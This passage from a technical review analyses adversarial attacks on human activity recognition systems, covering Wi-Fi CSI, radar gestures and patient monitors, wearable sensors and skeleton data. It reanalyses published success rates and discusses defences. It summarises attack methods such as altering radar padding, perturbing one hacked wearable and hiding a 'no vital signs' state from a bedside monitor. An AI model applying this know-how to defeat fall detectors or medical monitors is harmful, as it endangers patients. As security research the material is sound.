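In the first version, white-box success on the two activity datasets rose steeply between 40 and 20 dB. The table gives means and standard deviations.

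| Budget | UT-HAR | NTU-HAR |
|---|---|---|
| 40 dB | 5.7% ± 7.7 | 4.5% ± 6.2 |
| 20 dB | 55.8% ± 43.7 | 44.6% ± 40.5 |
| 10 dB | 62.3% ± 46.0 | 61.1% ± 45.6 |

At 10 dB, the standard deviations are close to their maximum. Success rates with a mean of 62.3% can have a standard deviation of at most about 48 percentage points, which occurs only if every result is either 0% or 100%. A standard deviation of 46 points therefore means that most attacks either nearly always worked or nearly always failed.

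This is probably because each average mixes ordinary attacks with constrained ones. Gopalakrishnan and Hailes used DeepFool, ordinary PGD and constrained PGD, and constrained PGD almost never succeeded. If the three methods have equal weight, the two unconstrained attacks must have averaged about 93% success on UT-HAR windows at 10 dB. An attacker with full access who ignores physical limits would therefore succeed much more often than the 62.3% average.

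The revised version has the same overall pattern. White-box success on activity recognition rises from 3.0% at 40 dB to 64.8% at 5 dB on the NTU-Fi dataset, and from 13.2% to 69.4% on CSI-Bench.

Constraints reduced success in both versions, but by very different amounts. In the first version, mean PGD success fell from 57.4% to 0.2% on UT-HAR and from 47.6% to 0.2% on NTU-HAR. The NTU-HAR test set has only 264 windows, so most constrained runs there probably fooled no windows at all. In the revision, constraints cut mean success from 53.5% to 27.1% in one comparison and from 75.4% to 19.3% in another. (The 75.4% is higher than the success rate at the strongest budget on either activity dataset, so the two sets of figures must average over different attacks.)

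An attack success rate of 19% or 27% is still a serious problem for a fall detector, while a rate of 0.2% would make it nearly immune. Gopalakrishnan and Hailes concluded from the first version that physical constraints almost entirely neutralise attacks. The revision supports only the weaker claim that these constraints cut the success rate by between half and three quarters.

### Did physics stop the attack, or the search method?

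The first version's results for universal perturbations, all with a 10 dB budget, suggest that the search method was partly responsible for the reduced attack success. Gopalakrishnan and Hailes varied two features of the attack and reported both under the heading of realism: whether the perturbation keeps the correlations described above, and whether the attacker averages her updates over a batch of windows instead of adjusting the perturbation to one window after another.

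| Correlations kept | Updates averaged | UT-HAR | NTU-HAR | Mean with NTU-HID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 61.5% | 45.0% | 48.3% |
| No | Yes | 41.5% | 33.2% | 31.7% |
| Yes | No | 20.2% | 32.5% | 22.4% |
| Yes | Yes | 0.5% | 0.8% | 0.8% |

Only the correlations come from the physics of radio. Averaging the updates is a choice about how to compute the attack, and an attacker who found that it ruined her results would stop doing it. The physical limits therefore reduce attack success from 48.3% to 22.4%, which is close to the revised version's figures for other attacks. The fall to 0.8% also required averaging the updates.

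The universal perturbation's 22.4% success rate at 10 dB also casts doubt on the near-zero result for constrained PGD. The universal perturbation is fixed and keeps the correlations. Constrained PGD could tailor its perturbation to each window, yet it succeeded at most 5% of the time at the same budget. An attacker who can tailor her perturbation can also use the fixed one, so a good search should do at least as well. The extra penalty may explain part of the difference, and so may a harder goal, if the constrained attacks aimed for a particular label. The smoothing can't explain it, because the universal perturbation was subject to the same kind of limit.

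The way the attack applies the limits may also weaken it. A true projection moves a forbidden perturbation to the nearest allowed one and leaves an allowed one unchanged. The smoothing steps change the perturbation every time, even if it is already smooth. Suppose one pass keeps 99% of a slow ripple and 80% of a faster one. After ten passes, 90% of the slow ripple remains but only 11% of the faster one, and the rescaling then brings the total back to full strength. PGD ran for 100 updates, so most of the faster ripple added in the early updates would be gone by the end, even if a real room could produce that ripple.

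A stronger attacker would smooth only once. She could choose an unsmoothed pattern $u$, set $\delta = Cu$, and calculate how each number in $u$ affects the score gap after smoothing, so that every update accounts for the smoothing. Until someone tests an attack like this, the constrained success rates estimate how well one method works, and the best attack within the same limits could do better.

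### Substitute models and the effect of size

Transfer attacks in the first version depended heavily on which model the attacker used as a substitute. The untargeted success rates were:

| Substitute and real model | 10 dB | 20 dB | 40 dB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both small | 83.2% | 57.1% | 4.1% |
| Both large | 16.2% | 2.2% | 0.1% |
| Small substitute, large real model | 9.6% | 0.6% | 0.01% |
| Large substitute, small real model | 16.0% | 2.5% | 0.2% |

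The 83.2% success rate overstates the threat from an outsider because all three small models use the same encoder, a network that compresses the window before the rest of the model classifies it. Later training adjusts the encoder for each model, but an attacker who has one small model still has a close approximation of most of another. The other rows are closer to what an outsider would face. Targeted attacks transferred even less successfully, with a 5.7% success rate between large models at 10 dB.

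Gopalakrishnan and Hailes concluded from the first version that small models are less robust. Universal perturbations fooled small models 36.7% of the time, compared with 14.3% for large models. White-box attacks also succeeded more often on small models, but only by 5 to 15 percentage points, with standard deviations around 40.

The small models differ from the large ones in design as well as size, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of size. In the revision, which uses a different set of models, simple architectures are more resilient. A manufacturer choosing a small model for a cheap sensor therefore has little reason to assume that its size makes it more or less vulnerable, and would have to test that model.

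### Activities and identities

The revised version's finding that activity recognition is far more vulnerable than person identification mixes the task with the attacker's goal. The first version used both goals on both tasks, which makes it possible to separate the two effects:

| Task | Any error | Chosen error |
|---|---|---|
| Activities (NTU-HAR) | 61.3% | 47.6% |
| People (NTU-HID) | 57.4% | 33.8% |

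The revision compares untargeted attacks on activities with targeted attacks on people, which gives a gap of 27.5 percentage points. When the attacker's goal is the same for both tasks, the gap is 3.9 points for untargeted attacks and 13.8 for targeted ones. About half or more of the apparent difference between the tasks therefore comes from the attacker's goal.

This breakdown is rough because only the untargeted averages include DeepFool, the two versions used different models, and there are fourteen people to identify but only six activities. Still, the first version gives little reason to think that person identification is much safer against untargeted attacks.

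Gopalakrishnan and Hailes also looked at how easily an attacker can hide each activity or make the classifier falsely report it. The pattern was very different on the UT-HAR and NTU-HAR datasets, even with the same type of network. Someone developing a fall detector therefore can't assume that falls will be hard to hide just because they were in another dataset.

### Training on attacked data

Adversarial training teaches a classifier to give the right label even under attack. At each training step, the developer attacks the current version of the model and then adjusts it to classify the attacked windows correctly. The objective is

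$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} J_\theta(x+\delta,y)\Big],$$

where $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters and $J$ is the loss. The inner maximum is the attacker's problem, which PGD solves approximately, and the outer minimum is the developer's. A variant called TRADES trains on the clean window and adds a penalty when the model's probabilities change under attack. The weight of the penalty sets how much clean accuracy the developer will give up for consistency.

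Gopalakrishnan and Hailes trained and tested both methods with 20 dB PGD attacks. The F1 score in the table accounts for both missed activities and false reports of them. It is averaged over the activities, and a perfect score is 100.

| Models and training | UT-HAR attack success | UT-HAR clean F1, before → after | NTU-HAR attack success | NTU-HAR clean F1, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
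| Small, adversarial training | 26.1% | 93.8 → 75.4 | 17.7% | 95.8 → 95.0 |
| Small, TRADES | 32.8% | 93.8 → 85.9 | 16.4% | 95.8 → 95.1 |
| Large, adversarial training | 12.2% | 96.3 → 97.8 | 12.3% | 95.7 → 97.6 |
| Large, TRADES | 14.3% | 96.3 → 96.4 | 10.1% | 95.7 → 96.3 |

If the earlier estimate of equal weights is right, unconstrained attacks at 20 dB fooled the undefended models on about 84% of UT-HAR windows and 67% of NTU-HAR windows, so both methods greatly reduce attack success. Large models lost no clean F1 with these defenses, but standard adversarial training lowered the clean F1 of small models on UT-HAR by 18 points, a large loss for a product that is rarely attacked.

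The test attack was the same type and size as the one in training, so the test doesn't show how these models would cope with a 10 dB attack or a universal perturbation. Kim and colleagues provide some evidence on an unfamiliar attack. They tried their router-based attack, GRAW, on an adversarially trained recogniser, and it did more damage than the two other over-the-air attacks they tested. The attacks can therefore keep much the same ranking even when the defence weakens all of them.

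Randomised smoothing offers a mathematical guarantee instead. The defender adds fresh Gaussian noise to many copies of a window, classifies each copy and reports the most common label. If that label wins on a share $p$ of noisy copies, with $p$ above one half, no perturbation shorter than

$$R = \sigma\,Q^{-1}(1-p)$$

can change the result. Here σ is the standard deviation of the added noise and $Q^{-1}$ is the function from the detection formula. The guarantee holds for every attack within that length, including ones nobody has invented yet.

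For CSI the guaranteed length is short. If every number in an NTU window has a standard deviation of 1, the window's length is about 414, and a 20 dB attack can have a length of 41. With $p$ = 99%, $R$ is 2.33σ, so covering that attack would require noise with a standard deviation of almost 18, compared with 1 for the readings themselves. A network might learn to average out some of this noise, because neighbouring readings carry similar information. Covering a 40 dB attack requires a standard deviation of only 1.8, but attacks that weak seldom succeeded even without added noise. Classifying hundreds of copies of each window would also be slow on the small household devices that Gopalakrishnan and Hailes have in mind.

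### Why attacks over the air still succeeded

Li and colleagues got their chosen label about 90% of the time with real transmissions, even though the benchmark's physical limits remove most of an attack's success. A large part of the reason is that they controlled the transmitter. The benchmark's limits describe changes that a room or a moving body could cause. An attacker who alters the pilot can multiply the CSI at each frequency by any factor she picks, such as 0.5 at one frequency and 3 at the next. Her changes don't have to be smooth across frequency unless someone checks for it.

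The attacker's real limits are different, and in one respect stricter. She can't adjust a receiver's antennas separately, because they all get the same factor at a given frequency. Kim and colleagues found that GRAW, an attack subject to such limits, needed a perturbation at most 1.9 dB stronger (about 24% larger in amplitude) than attacks on stored data to remove 80% of a recogniser's accuracy. The comparison used recordings, and a live test followed a similar trend.

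The over-the-air perturbations may also have been much bigger than those in the benchmark. Gopalakrishnan and Hailes subtract each frequency's average and divide by its standard deviation before the attack, so their budgets are relative to the signal's fluctuations. If a frequency has an average amplitude of 10 and a standard deviation of 1, a 10 dB budget allows a typical change of 0.32, or about 3% of the amplitude. In the live test, GRAW needed 79% of the pilot's amplitude to reduce recognition to chance. Comparing only the decibel figures would hide most of this difference.

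Li and colleagues' attacker also knew the classifier and its window settings, and the attack was much less effective with a substitute model or in an unfamiliar room. *Security Analysis of WiFi-based Sensing Systems* (2024), which introduced the universal attack WiIntruder, argues that a practical attack has to account for signal distortion in transit and use a single perturbation that works on several models. An attacker who knows the model and whose target stays in the same place can largely avoid both problems.

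The benchmark's constrained results are therefore most relevant to an attacker who must pass a check that the CSI looks physically plausible. The laws of radio propagation, which Gopalakrishnan and Hailes describe as a natural defence, don't stop a transmitter from sending an implausible signal, so a sensor gets this protection only if its manufacturer builds in the check.

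## Attacks on radar and on body-worn sensors

Hardly anyone looks at the data from a home radar, and someone wearing a watch or carrying a phone can fake its data just by moving. Researchers have tested most attacks on both kinds of sensor by altering stored data, so the success rates mainly measure how easily the classifiers are fooled.

### What a radar recogniser receives

The simplest Doppler sensors output a single number that rises and falls as something moves in front of them. More elaborate radars produce range-Doppler frames, which are heat maps with distance on one axis and speed towards or away from the radar on the other. Brightness shows the strength of the echo. A person standing still appears as a bright patch at zero speed. If she waves, a fainter patch appears at about the same distance but at other speeds. A neural network can classify a sequence of these frames as if it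 were a short black-and-white film.

### Silencing a bedside monitor

Han and colleagues credit Yang, Zhao and Yan's 2020 paper, *Adversarial Vulnerability in Doppler-based Human Activity Recognition*, with the first attack on activity recognition from Doppler sensors. The attacked network monitors a patient with two simple sensors and distinguishes walking in the room, lying on the bed, turning over on the bed and "no vital signs". The recordings for "no vital signs" came from an empty room.

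The study used 42 recordings, half of them for testing. Sliding a 256-reading window along the 21 test recordings one reading at a time produced 19,845 windows. Neighbouring windows share 255 readings, so the results are much less certain than 19,845 independent windows would make them.

The attacker had a copy of the network and aimed to cause any misclassification, not a particular one. The last column of the table gives the largest change allowed to each reading, in standard deviations of the clean signal.

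| State | Accuracy without attack | Fast gradient sign method | Basic iterative method | Carlini–Wagner | Limit relative to the signal's variation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No vital signs | 97.3% | 39.2% | 11.3% | 15.0% | 0.36 |
| Lying on bed | 93.3% | 70.8% | 68.7% | 68.8% | 0.04 |
| Turning on bed | 91.0% | 69.6% | 56.0% | 41.8% | 0.15 |
| Walking in room | 87.2% | 43.8% | 31.7% | 43.1% | 0.34 |

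Yang and colleagues report accuracy losses of up to 85%, but that figure is only for the worst state under the most effective attack. Averaged over the four states, the basic iterative method lowered accuracy from 92% to 42%. The most resistant state, lying on the bed, also had by far the tightest limit relative to its variation, so the table doesn't show that it is inherently safer.

Errors on the worst state, "no vital signs", matter most, though. The other three labels all describe a living person, so any wrong label would keep the alarm from sounding.

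A constant level in the readings, like gravity in accelerometer data, makes the perturbations look smaller than they are. In the empty room, the readings stay near 1,600 and the attacker could change each by 1.7, which is about −60 dB relative to that level. But the standard deviation of the readings is only 4.76, and relative to that, the same change is about −9 dB.

Yang and colleagues also point out that the attack hardly changes the signal's standard deviation. This is weak evidence of stealth. The variances of uncorrelated signals add, so even an uncorrelated perturbation with a third of the signal's standard deviation would raise the standard deviation by only about 5%.

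### Altering the frames where nothing happens

In *Investigating the significance of adversarial attacks and their relation to interpretability*, Ozbulak, Vandersmissen and colleagues (2021) used only targeted attacks, against networks that recognise six hand gestures from range-Doppler frames. The dataset contains 2,347 recordings of nine people making gestures such as swiping left, drumming and giving a thumbs up. The researchers trained networks on two separate groups of people to test attacks in which the attacker's substitute network has learned from different people than the target network.

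| What the attacker has | Basic iterative method | Carlini–Wagner | Padding only |
|---|---|---|---|
| A copy of the network | 100% | 97–99% | 74–84% |
| The same design, trained on other people | 35–79% | 31–54% | 51–68% |
| Another design, trained on the same people | 28–35% | 27–30% | 28–48% |
| Another design, trained on other people | 19–30% | 18–21% | 25–41% |

The ranges cover two designs, a small convolutional network and one with about twelve times as many parameters. The Carlini–Wagner method is slow, and it did slightly worse than the simpler method mainly because Ozbulak and colleagues limited the time for computing each attack.

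The last column shows the results of an attack on padding. The networks need exactly 50 frames, so the software pads shorter recordings with copies of a typical frame. Ozbulak and colleagues changed only this padding and left every frame of the gesture alone. When the attacker had a copy of the network, the attack still produced her chosen label in most cases. It also outperformed the other two attacks in most transfer tests.

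An attacker can compute the padding once and reuse it on later gestures. The padding attack fails on gestures that leave little or no room for padding, such as drumming and shaking, which last about three seconds on average. It also needs a larger overall change. When the attacker had a copy of the network, the typical padding perturbation was about 7 to 18 times as large, in the $L_2$ norm, as a Carlini–Wagner perturbation. The Carlini–Wagner method could alter any frame, and it put most of its change into the frames that mattered most to the prediction and little into the padding.

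Ozbulak and colleagues stress that the altered padding is hard to spot by eye, since no value typically changes by more than about 3 of 255 brightness levels. But the attack should be one of the easiest for a program to detect. The software inserted the padding, so it can compare each value with the original and flag any difference without false alarms. It could also overwrite the padding before classification.

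The attacker also needs access to the inside of the system, because the padding never passes through the air. If the recogniser filled its windows with real frames from before and after the gesture instead of padding, the easy check would no longer work, but the attacker would have to alter real echoes, or at least the frames the radar makes from them.

In *Universal Targeted Adversarial Attacks Against mmWave-based Human Activity Recognition* (2023), Xie, Jiang and colleagues looked for one universal perturbation per target label. They attacked two recognisers of fitness exercises, one using heat maps and one using a three-dimensional grid of reflecting points, and reported an average success rate above 90%. They altered digital data, not radio signals. The success rate would probably fall if the perturbation had to resemble real echoes, since success on Wi-Fi fell when Gopalakrishnan and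 Hailes imposed physical limits. Such echoes are difficult to produce, and some researchers have instead combined a reflector with corrupted training data.

### What "unnoticeable" means for a heat map

A person can tell whether an altered photograph still shows a dog, but Ozbulak and colleagues call radar frames "significantly harder to interpret by humans". A carer probably could not tell whether a radar frame showed a wave or a fall, so if the original and altered frames look alike to her, that is only weak evidence that the attack is well hidden.

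For radar, it makes more sense to ask whether the frames could have come from a moving body, whose change in distance must match its speed. The gesture recordings contain about 23 frames a second, so a hand approaching at 0.5 metres a second should be about 22 cm closer after ten frames. If an attacker adds a bright patch at that speed but leaves it at the same distance, the frames show a hand that is approaching but never gets closer. A program could check for this mismatch, though a person would be unlikely to notice it.

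The check is limited because echoes from the torso, arms and furniture overlap, and a small radar can't measure distance very finely. A faint perturbation spread over half a million values may also never form a patch that a program could track, in which case finding it would require a statistical detector.

### Which attacks carry over between wearables

Sah and Ghasemzadeh tested transfer attacks on accelerometer data from three public datasets. In UCI, 30 people wore a phone at the waist in a laboratory. In MHEALTH, ten people wore devices on the chest, wrist and ankle. In Daily Log, seven people went about their usual day and chose where to carry the device.

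Sah and Ghasemzadeh allowed large perturbations. They scaled all readings to lie between −1 and 1, and in the tests between models they let the attacker change each value by up to 0.5, a quarter of the full range. In the other tests the limit went up to 0.9. They measured the share of attacked windows that the target model mislabelled or, in targeted attacks, gave the attacker's chosen label.

| Attack computed on → tested on | Any error | Chosen error |
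|---|---|---|
| Neural network → five other types of model, UCI | 84–90% | 25–42% |
| The same, MHEALTH | 80–86% | 5–72% |
| The same, Daily Log | 52–80% | 0.1–6% |
| Chest → ankle | 0–40% | About 0% |
| Wrist → chest | Up to over 90% | Up to 80% |
| Ankle → wrist | Up to 98% | 0% |
| UCI → MHEALTH | Up to 40% | 0% |
| Daily Log → UCI | Up to 83% | Up to 12% |

The first three rows give results for the basic iterative method, and the rest cover several methods and budgets. In a separate test, Sah and Ghasemzadeh trained the substitute model on data from half of the people in a dataset and the target model on data from the other half. Attacks still caused many errors, but they rarely produced the label the attacker chose.

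This difference between the goals makes sense, because an untargeted attack transfers if the second model makes any mistake, while a targeted attack transfers only if it makes the same mistake as the first.

An attack fitted precisely to one model can also transfer poorly to others. When any wrong label counted as success, the Carlini–Wagner method fooled the substitute network on practically every window, but only 3% to 51% of those windows fooled the other models. The method looks for a change that barely crosses the substitute's decision boundary, and other models usually have their boundaries in different places.

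The results for body positions are harder to interpret because Sah and Ghasemzadeh gave the target model altered windows from a sensor at a different position. To attack the ankle model, they fed it altered chest recordings. The target models already mislabelled 76% to 81% of clean windows from another position, so an untargeted success rate of 98% may be a poor measure of the perturbation's effect. A real attacker would more likely perturb the victim's own ankle readings, which this test doesn't cover.

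How they count successful attacks is also unclear. The ankle model mislabelled 81% of clean chest windows, yet the reported success rate of the untargeted attack on that model was at most 40%. Either they left out windows that the model already got wrong, or the attack made the model more accurate.

The 80% targeted rate from wrist to chest is the most surprising result. Sah and Ghasemzadeh suggest that the attack transferred because the two sensors are close together. But the target label was "sitting", and a chest model given wrist data may label many clean windows as "sitting" anyway. They don't report how often this happens, so the 80% rate could be good evidence of transfer or hardly any.

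A larger perturbation limit sometimes made a targeted attack transfer less well between datasets. When the limit for the basic iterative method increased from 0.1 to 0.9, success rose from 52% to 97% on the Daily Log substitute but fell from 12% to 4% on the UCI model. The larger perturbations seem to have exploited quirks of the substitute that the UCI model didn't have.

Sah and Ghasemzadeh advise manufacturers to train on private data and, where possible, to use decision trees or nearest-neighbour models, which classify a window by comparing it with similar training examples. Private data should make it harder for an attacker to build a good substitute model. The advice about models has weaker support, because untargeted attacks using the basic iterative method on Daily Log fooled the decision tree 80% of the time and the other four models 52% to 55% of the time. Decision trees did better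 against some targeted attacks, so the advice might suit a manufacturer who worries only about those.

### Altering one device out of three

An attacker may be able to break into one cheap sensor but not the rest of the system. Kurniawan and colleagues tested this case on the three-device system described earlier. Their attacker had a copy of the classifier and wanted it to output a label she chose. She could read and change the ankle device's nine channels but could not see the current readings from the chest or wrist.

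The attacker trained a network to produce the perturbations from the ankle readings alone. To train it, she needed to know roughly how the chest and wrist usually move when the ankle moves in a certain way. In the best case, she had real recordings from all three devices. Otherwise, she used a second network, trained on data from three or five other people, to estimate the chest and wrist readings.

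With the real recordings, the attack produced the chosen label more than half the time for every pair of activities. It succeeded every time in changing "raising the arms" to "bending the knees", and least often in changing "jogging" to "running". As in Li and colleagues' radio tests, a similar pair of activities wasn't easier to confuse.

The attack succeeded less often as the attacker's guesses about the other sensors got worse. With the network trained on three people, she could still often turn "raising the arms" into "walking", but mostly failed to turn it into "jogging" or "jumping". To find out why, Kurniawan and colleagues estimated how much each channel contributed to the label. For "walking", the altered ankle channels mattered most, and the attacker knew those exactly. In other cases, the ankle readings changed how the classifier used the untouched chest and wrist readings, so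 she needed to know those readings too.

The study didn't measure stealth. The altered data differed greatly from normal data for the chosen activity, because the attacker's network had learned to produce data that the classifier would label as that activity, not to imitate the movement. Kurniawan and colleagues suggest that a defender could look for inconsistencies between the hacked device and the others.

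### Why sensors that agree are hard to fool separately

An accelerometer and a gyroscope in the same device measure the same movement in different ways. Suppose someone slowly turns her wrist by 90 degrees. The gyroscope measures the speed of the turn, and adding up its readings over time should give 90 degrees. The accelerometer measures gravity, and its reading should shift from one axis to another. If an attacker alters only the gyroscope data to show a turn that never happened, the accelerometer will still show gravity on the original axis.

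A simple calculation shows how much this helps the defender. Suppose the software estimates the same quantity from each sensor, such as a change in tilt. In clean data, both estimates follow a Gaussian distribution with standard deviation σ, and their correlation is ρ. If the attacker shifts one estimate by an amount $d$, the defender can use the other to predict what it should have been, and the size of the shift relative to the remaining uncertainty is

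$$\frac{d}{\sigma\sqrt{1-\rho^2}}.$$

With ρ = 0.95 and $d$ = σ, this is 3.2. By the detection formula from earlier, the defender has a 94% chance of catching the change in one window at a false-alarm rate of 5%. With only one sensor, her chance would be 26%. Her chance is also 26% if the attacker shifts both estimates by σ in the same direction, because the two sensors still agree.

An attacker who has taken over a whole device can therefore avoid this check by altering its accelerometer and gyroscope together. The defender then has to compare readings from devices on different parts of the body, which agree much less closely because a person can walk with her hands in her pockets or move her arms while standing still. Even within one device, the check is weaker during vigorous movement because the accelerometer measures the movement as well as gravity.

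A classifier that receives data from several sensors doesn't necessarily check whether their readings are consistent with each other. Kurniawan and colleagues' classifier used all three devices and still accepted readings that no body would produce. The manufacturer has to add the comparison or train the classifier on data in which the sensors disagree.

### An attack designed for stealth

*STAR-RL* (Kurniawan, 2026), a January preprint that has not been peer-reviewed, describes a targeted attack on the same MHEALTH data that is designed to be stealthy. The attack can alter accelerometer, gyroscope, magnetometer and electrocardiogram readings. For each window, a controller chooses among four attack methods and their settings. It learns these choices by reinforcement learning, trying different ones and receiving a reward for good results.

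The attack succeeded in 95.2% of cases, compared with 88.6% for projected gradient descent, 69% for the Carlini–Wagner method and 6% for the fast gradient sign method. Removing the choice of methods lowered the success rate by 6.6 percentage points, to the same rate as projected gradient descent, and removing "optimal target selection" lowered it by 5.4 points. If this second feature picks whichever wrong label is easiest to reach, part of the attack's lead over the older methods comes from having an easier goal than an attack that must turn a fall into "sitting".

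To avoid detection, the attack is supposed to concentrate its changes on gyroscopes and magnetometers, which Kurniawan considers noisier than accelerometers and electrocardiograms. This is sound in principle because a detector has to tolerate more variation in a noisy channel. The preprint's evidence is that 51.35% of the perturbation's energy went to these sensors.

If the classifier uses all 23 of the dataset's channels, that share is no higher than chance, because 12 of them belong to gyroscopes and magnetometers and an evenly spread perturbation would put 52.2% of its energy there. The share also doesn't measure how often a detector would catch the attack. An attacker who alters a gyroscope because it is noisy may also make it disagree with the accelerometer beside it, and a detector that compares the two might catch her more easily than one that checks each channel separately.

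### Fooling the sensor without changing the data

An attacker can also use strong sound or vibration to disturb the tiny moving parts of the motion sensors in phones and watches, even while the wearer stays still. This interference is hard to control precisely, so it would better suit an attacker who wants to cause any error than one who wants a particular label. It may also affect the accelerometer and the gyroscope differently, and a defender could look for that difference.

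The wearer can more easily fool a classifier by moving in misleading ways, which requires neither a copy of the classifier nor any computation. In *Making Activity Recognition Robust against Deceptive Behavior*, Saeb, Körding and Mohr (2015) asked 14 people to trick a phone's activity classifier this way, for example by shaking the phone while sitting so that the classifier reported walking. When someone succeeded, the researchers retrained the classifier on the trick and asked the person to try again, until the tricks stopped working. Some people never fooled the classifier, and others gave up only after five rounds of retraining.

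Classifiers trained only on normal activities identified the true activity about 38% of the time when people were trying to deceive them. Adding examples of deception to the training data raised this to about 84%. Training on deceptive examples from some people also helped the classifier resist deception by others, so a manufacturer might not need examples from every customer.

The remedy resembles adversarial training, except that people rather than an algorithm look for the classifier's mistakes. A study of fourteen people is a fairly weak test of it, since a customer with an insurance discount at stake could practise for months.

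Comparing sensors would not catch an insurance customer who moves a phone to imitate walking. The phone really does move, so its accelerometer and gyroscope agree. The perturbation-to-signal ratio has no meaning here because there is no clean window to compare with the altered one. A relative in the same room would notice at once, but the insurer sees only the data, so its classifier has to distinguish walking from the imitation. This gets harder as the imitation gets closer to real exercise, although a close imitation might be more tiring than walking.

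## Skeleton data and the human observer

Because people can watch skeleton data as a stick figure, an attack on it may have to fool a viewer as well as the classifier. The attacker also has few numbers in which to hide a change, since a skeleton with 25 joints has only 75 coordinates per frame, while a photograph has thousands of pixels. Wang, He and colleagues (2021) point out in *Understanding the Robustness of Skeleton-based Action Recognition under Adversarial Attack* that people easily notice even a small displacement of a single joint.

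### The same size can look very different

Suppose an attacker shifts every joint one centimetre to the left for a whole recording. The stick figure moves exactly as before. If she instead alternates the one-centimetre shift between left and right on successive frames, at 30 frames a second, the perturbation has the same Euclidean length, but the figure shakes violently because each joint has an extra acceleration of about 36 m/s², more than three times gravity.

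The direction in which a joint moves also matters. Moving the wrist one centimetre directly away from the elbow stretches a 25 cm forearm by 4%, while moving it one centimetre sideways changes the length by less than 0.1% and turns the forearm by about two degrees.

Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Understanding the Adversarial Vulnerability of Skeleton-based Action Recognition*, measured this effect on a real classifier. The Carlini–Wagner method needed changes averaging 0.278 in $L_2$ length to cause any error, while their own method, which takes the body's limits into account, needed 0.330. Yet the smaller perturbation changed bone lengths by 4.7% on average, compared with 1.9% for the larger, and the body's kinetic energy by 13%, compared with 1.7%.

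### Keeping the skeleton human

Zheng and colleagues imagine someone who kicks another person in front of a surveillance camera and wants the system to report "drinking water". To fool a real camera, the attacker would have to perform the altered movement, so it must be physically possible as well as hard to notice. They therefore limit three things:

| Constraint | Usual tolerance | What a viewer may see if the attack breaks it |
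|---|---|---|
| Bone length | 1–3% | Limbs that stretch and shrink |
| Joint angle | About 6–12 degrees | Limbs that bend oddly |
| Speed of each joint | Up to 10% | Sudden jerks or impossibly fast movement |

The speed limit is relative, so an attacker can alter a swinging hand much more than a foot that is almost still.

For a bone of length $B$ in the original and $B'$ in the attacked motion, the constraint is

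$$\max\left(\frac{|B'-B|}{B}-\epsilon,\ 0\right)=0.$$

The left side is zero while the bone stays within the tolerance $\epsilon$ and grows once the bone exceeds it. The optimiser adds a penalty to the misclassification loss for each violation and keeps raising that penalty while the violation lasts. A weight β sets how strongly the optimiser enforces the limits.

On Kinetics, a dataset of skeletons from YouTube videos with 400 actions, raising β had very different effects on the two goals:

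| Classifier and goal | β = 0.1 | β = 1 | β = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HCN, any error | 100% | 100% | 98.8% |
| HCN, chosen error | 90.2% | 67.2% | 17.2% |
| 2s-AGCN, any error | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 2s-AGCN, chosen error | 99.2% | 98.8% | 98.4% |

HCN is a convolutional network, and 2s-AGCN is a graph network that treats joints as points and bones as links between them. 2s-AGCN appears vulnerable to attacks that aim for a chosen wrong label, even under tight limits, but at β = 10 these attacks changed the skeletons' bone lengths by 4.9% on average, well above the usual tolerance. On HCN, the average change was 1.4%, and most attacks failed. Zheng and colleagues altered recorded data in all these tests, so it is not known whether a person could perform the movements.

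### SMART and its three modes

SMART, the attack by Wang and colleagues, has no hard limits. It minimises a weighted sum of a misclassification loss $L_c$ and a perceptual loss $L_p$:

$$L = 0.4\,L_c + 0.6\,L_p, \qquad L_p = 0.7\,l_{\text{bone}} + 0.3\,l_{\text{dyn}}.$$

The first part of $L_p$ penalises changes in bone length. The second compares the positions $q$ and accelerations $\ddot q$ of the original motion with those of the attacked motion, $\hat q$:

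$$l_{\text{dyn}} = 0.6\,\|q-\hat q\|_2^2 + 0.4\,\|\ddot q-\ddot{\hat q}\|_2^2 .$$

Matching the original's acceleration removes jitter while preserving a jump, which minimising acceleration would flatten. An earlier version of the study, *SMART* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2019), also gives the spine joints twice the weight of the others, because viewers were more sensitive to jitter in the torso.

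The attack has three modes, which differ only in $L_c$. The first aims for any label other than the true one. The second evens out the classifier's probabilities until the true label is no longer among the N most likely. The third aims for a specific label, which Wang and colleagues picked at random. They attacked only motions that the classifier had recognised correctly, and measured how often each mode succeeded. The ranges below cover three datasets. HDM05 (65 actions) and MHAD (11 actions) come from motion capture, and NTU (60 actions) comes from a depth camera.

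| Classifier | Any other label | True label outside the top five | Specified label |
|---|---|---|---|
| HRNN | 99.6–100% | 99.6–100% | 49–67% |
| ST-GCN | 99.6–100% | 71–91% | 67–100% |
| AS-GCN | 93–99% | 22–83% | 40–99% |
| DGNN | 93–96% | 74–98% | 96–100% |
| 2s-AGCN | 96–100% | 32–100% | 97–100% |
| Average | 98% | 80% | 80% |

DGNN gave the specified label more often than it had given any wrong label at all in the first mode. Every specified label is also an error, so the first mode must have missed some errors it could have caused. Its success rates are therefore better read as minimums.

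The middle mode resembles denial of sensing, but the success rate alone isn't enough to establish whether it achieves that. A classifier that ranked the actions at random would leave the true one outside its top five 55% of the time on MHAD and 92% of the time on HDM05 and NTU. SMART averaged 60% on MHAD, 87% on HDM05 and 94% on NTU. Against AS-GCN and 2s-AGCN on MHAD, it reached only 22% and 32%, so their top five still contained the true action far more often than they would by chance.

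SMART needs a copy of the classifier or a good substitute. Perturbations computed on 2s-AGCN caused errors on about 98% of motions in three other classifiers but only 3% in a fourth, MS-G3D.

### An attack that sees only the label

*BASAR* (Diao, Shao and colleagues, 2021) does not need a substitute classifier. The attacker sends motions to the real classifier and sees only the label it returns. She starts with a different motion that already has a wrong label, or the label she wants, and gradually changes it to resemble the motion she is attacking.

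In each round, the attacker first shifts the altered motion randomly along the class boundary to avoid getting stuck, then brings it closer to the original motion. The attacker then makes it more natural by restoring the bone lengths, keeping the joints within human limits and matching the original's acceleration. If this last step brings back the correct label, the attacker moves back towards the last version that still fooled the classifier.

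BASAR succeeded on every motion in every test. This is less impressive than it sounds, because the search begins with a success and keeps only changes that preserve it. The useful measure is how close the final motion comes to the original. On HDM05, the results were:

| Classifier | Average displacement, any error → chosen error | Motions within bone and joint limits, any error → chosen error |
|---|---|---|
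| ST-GCN | 0.13 → 4.97 | 99.55% → 56.98% |
| MS-G3D | 0.76 → 4.34 | 0.13% → 1.64% |
| SGN | 11.53 → 16.31 | 60.52% → 20.96% |

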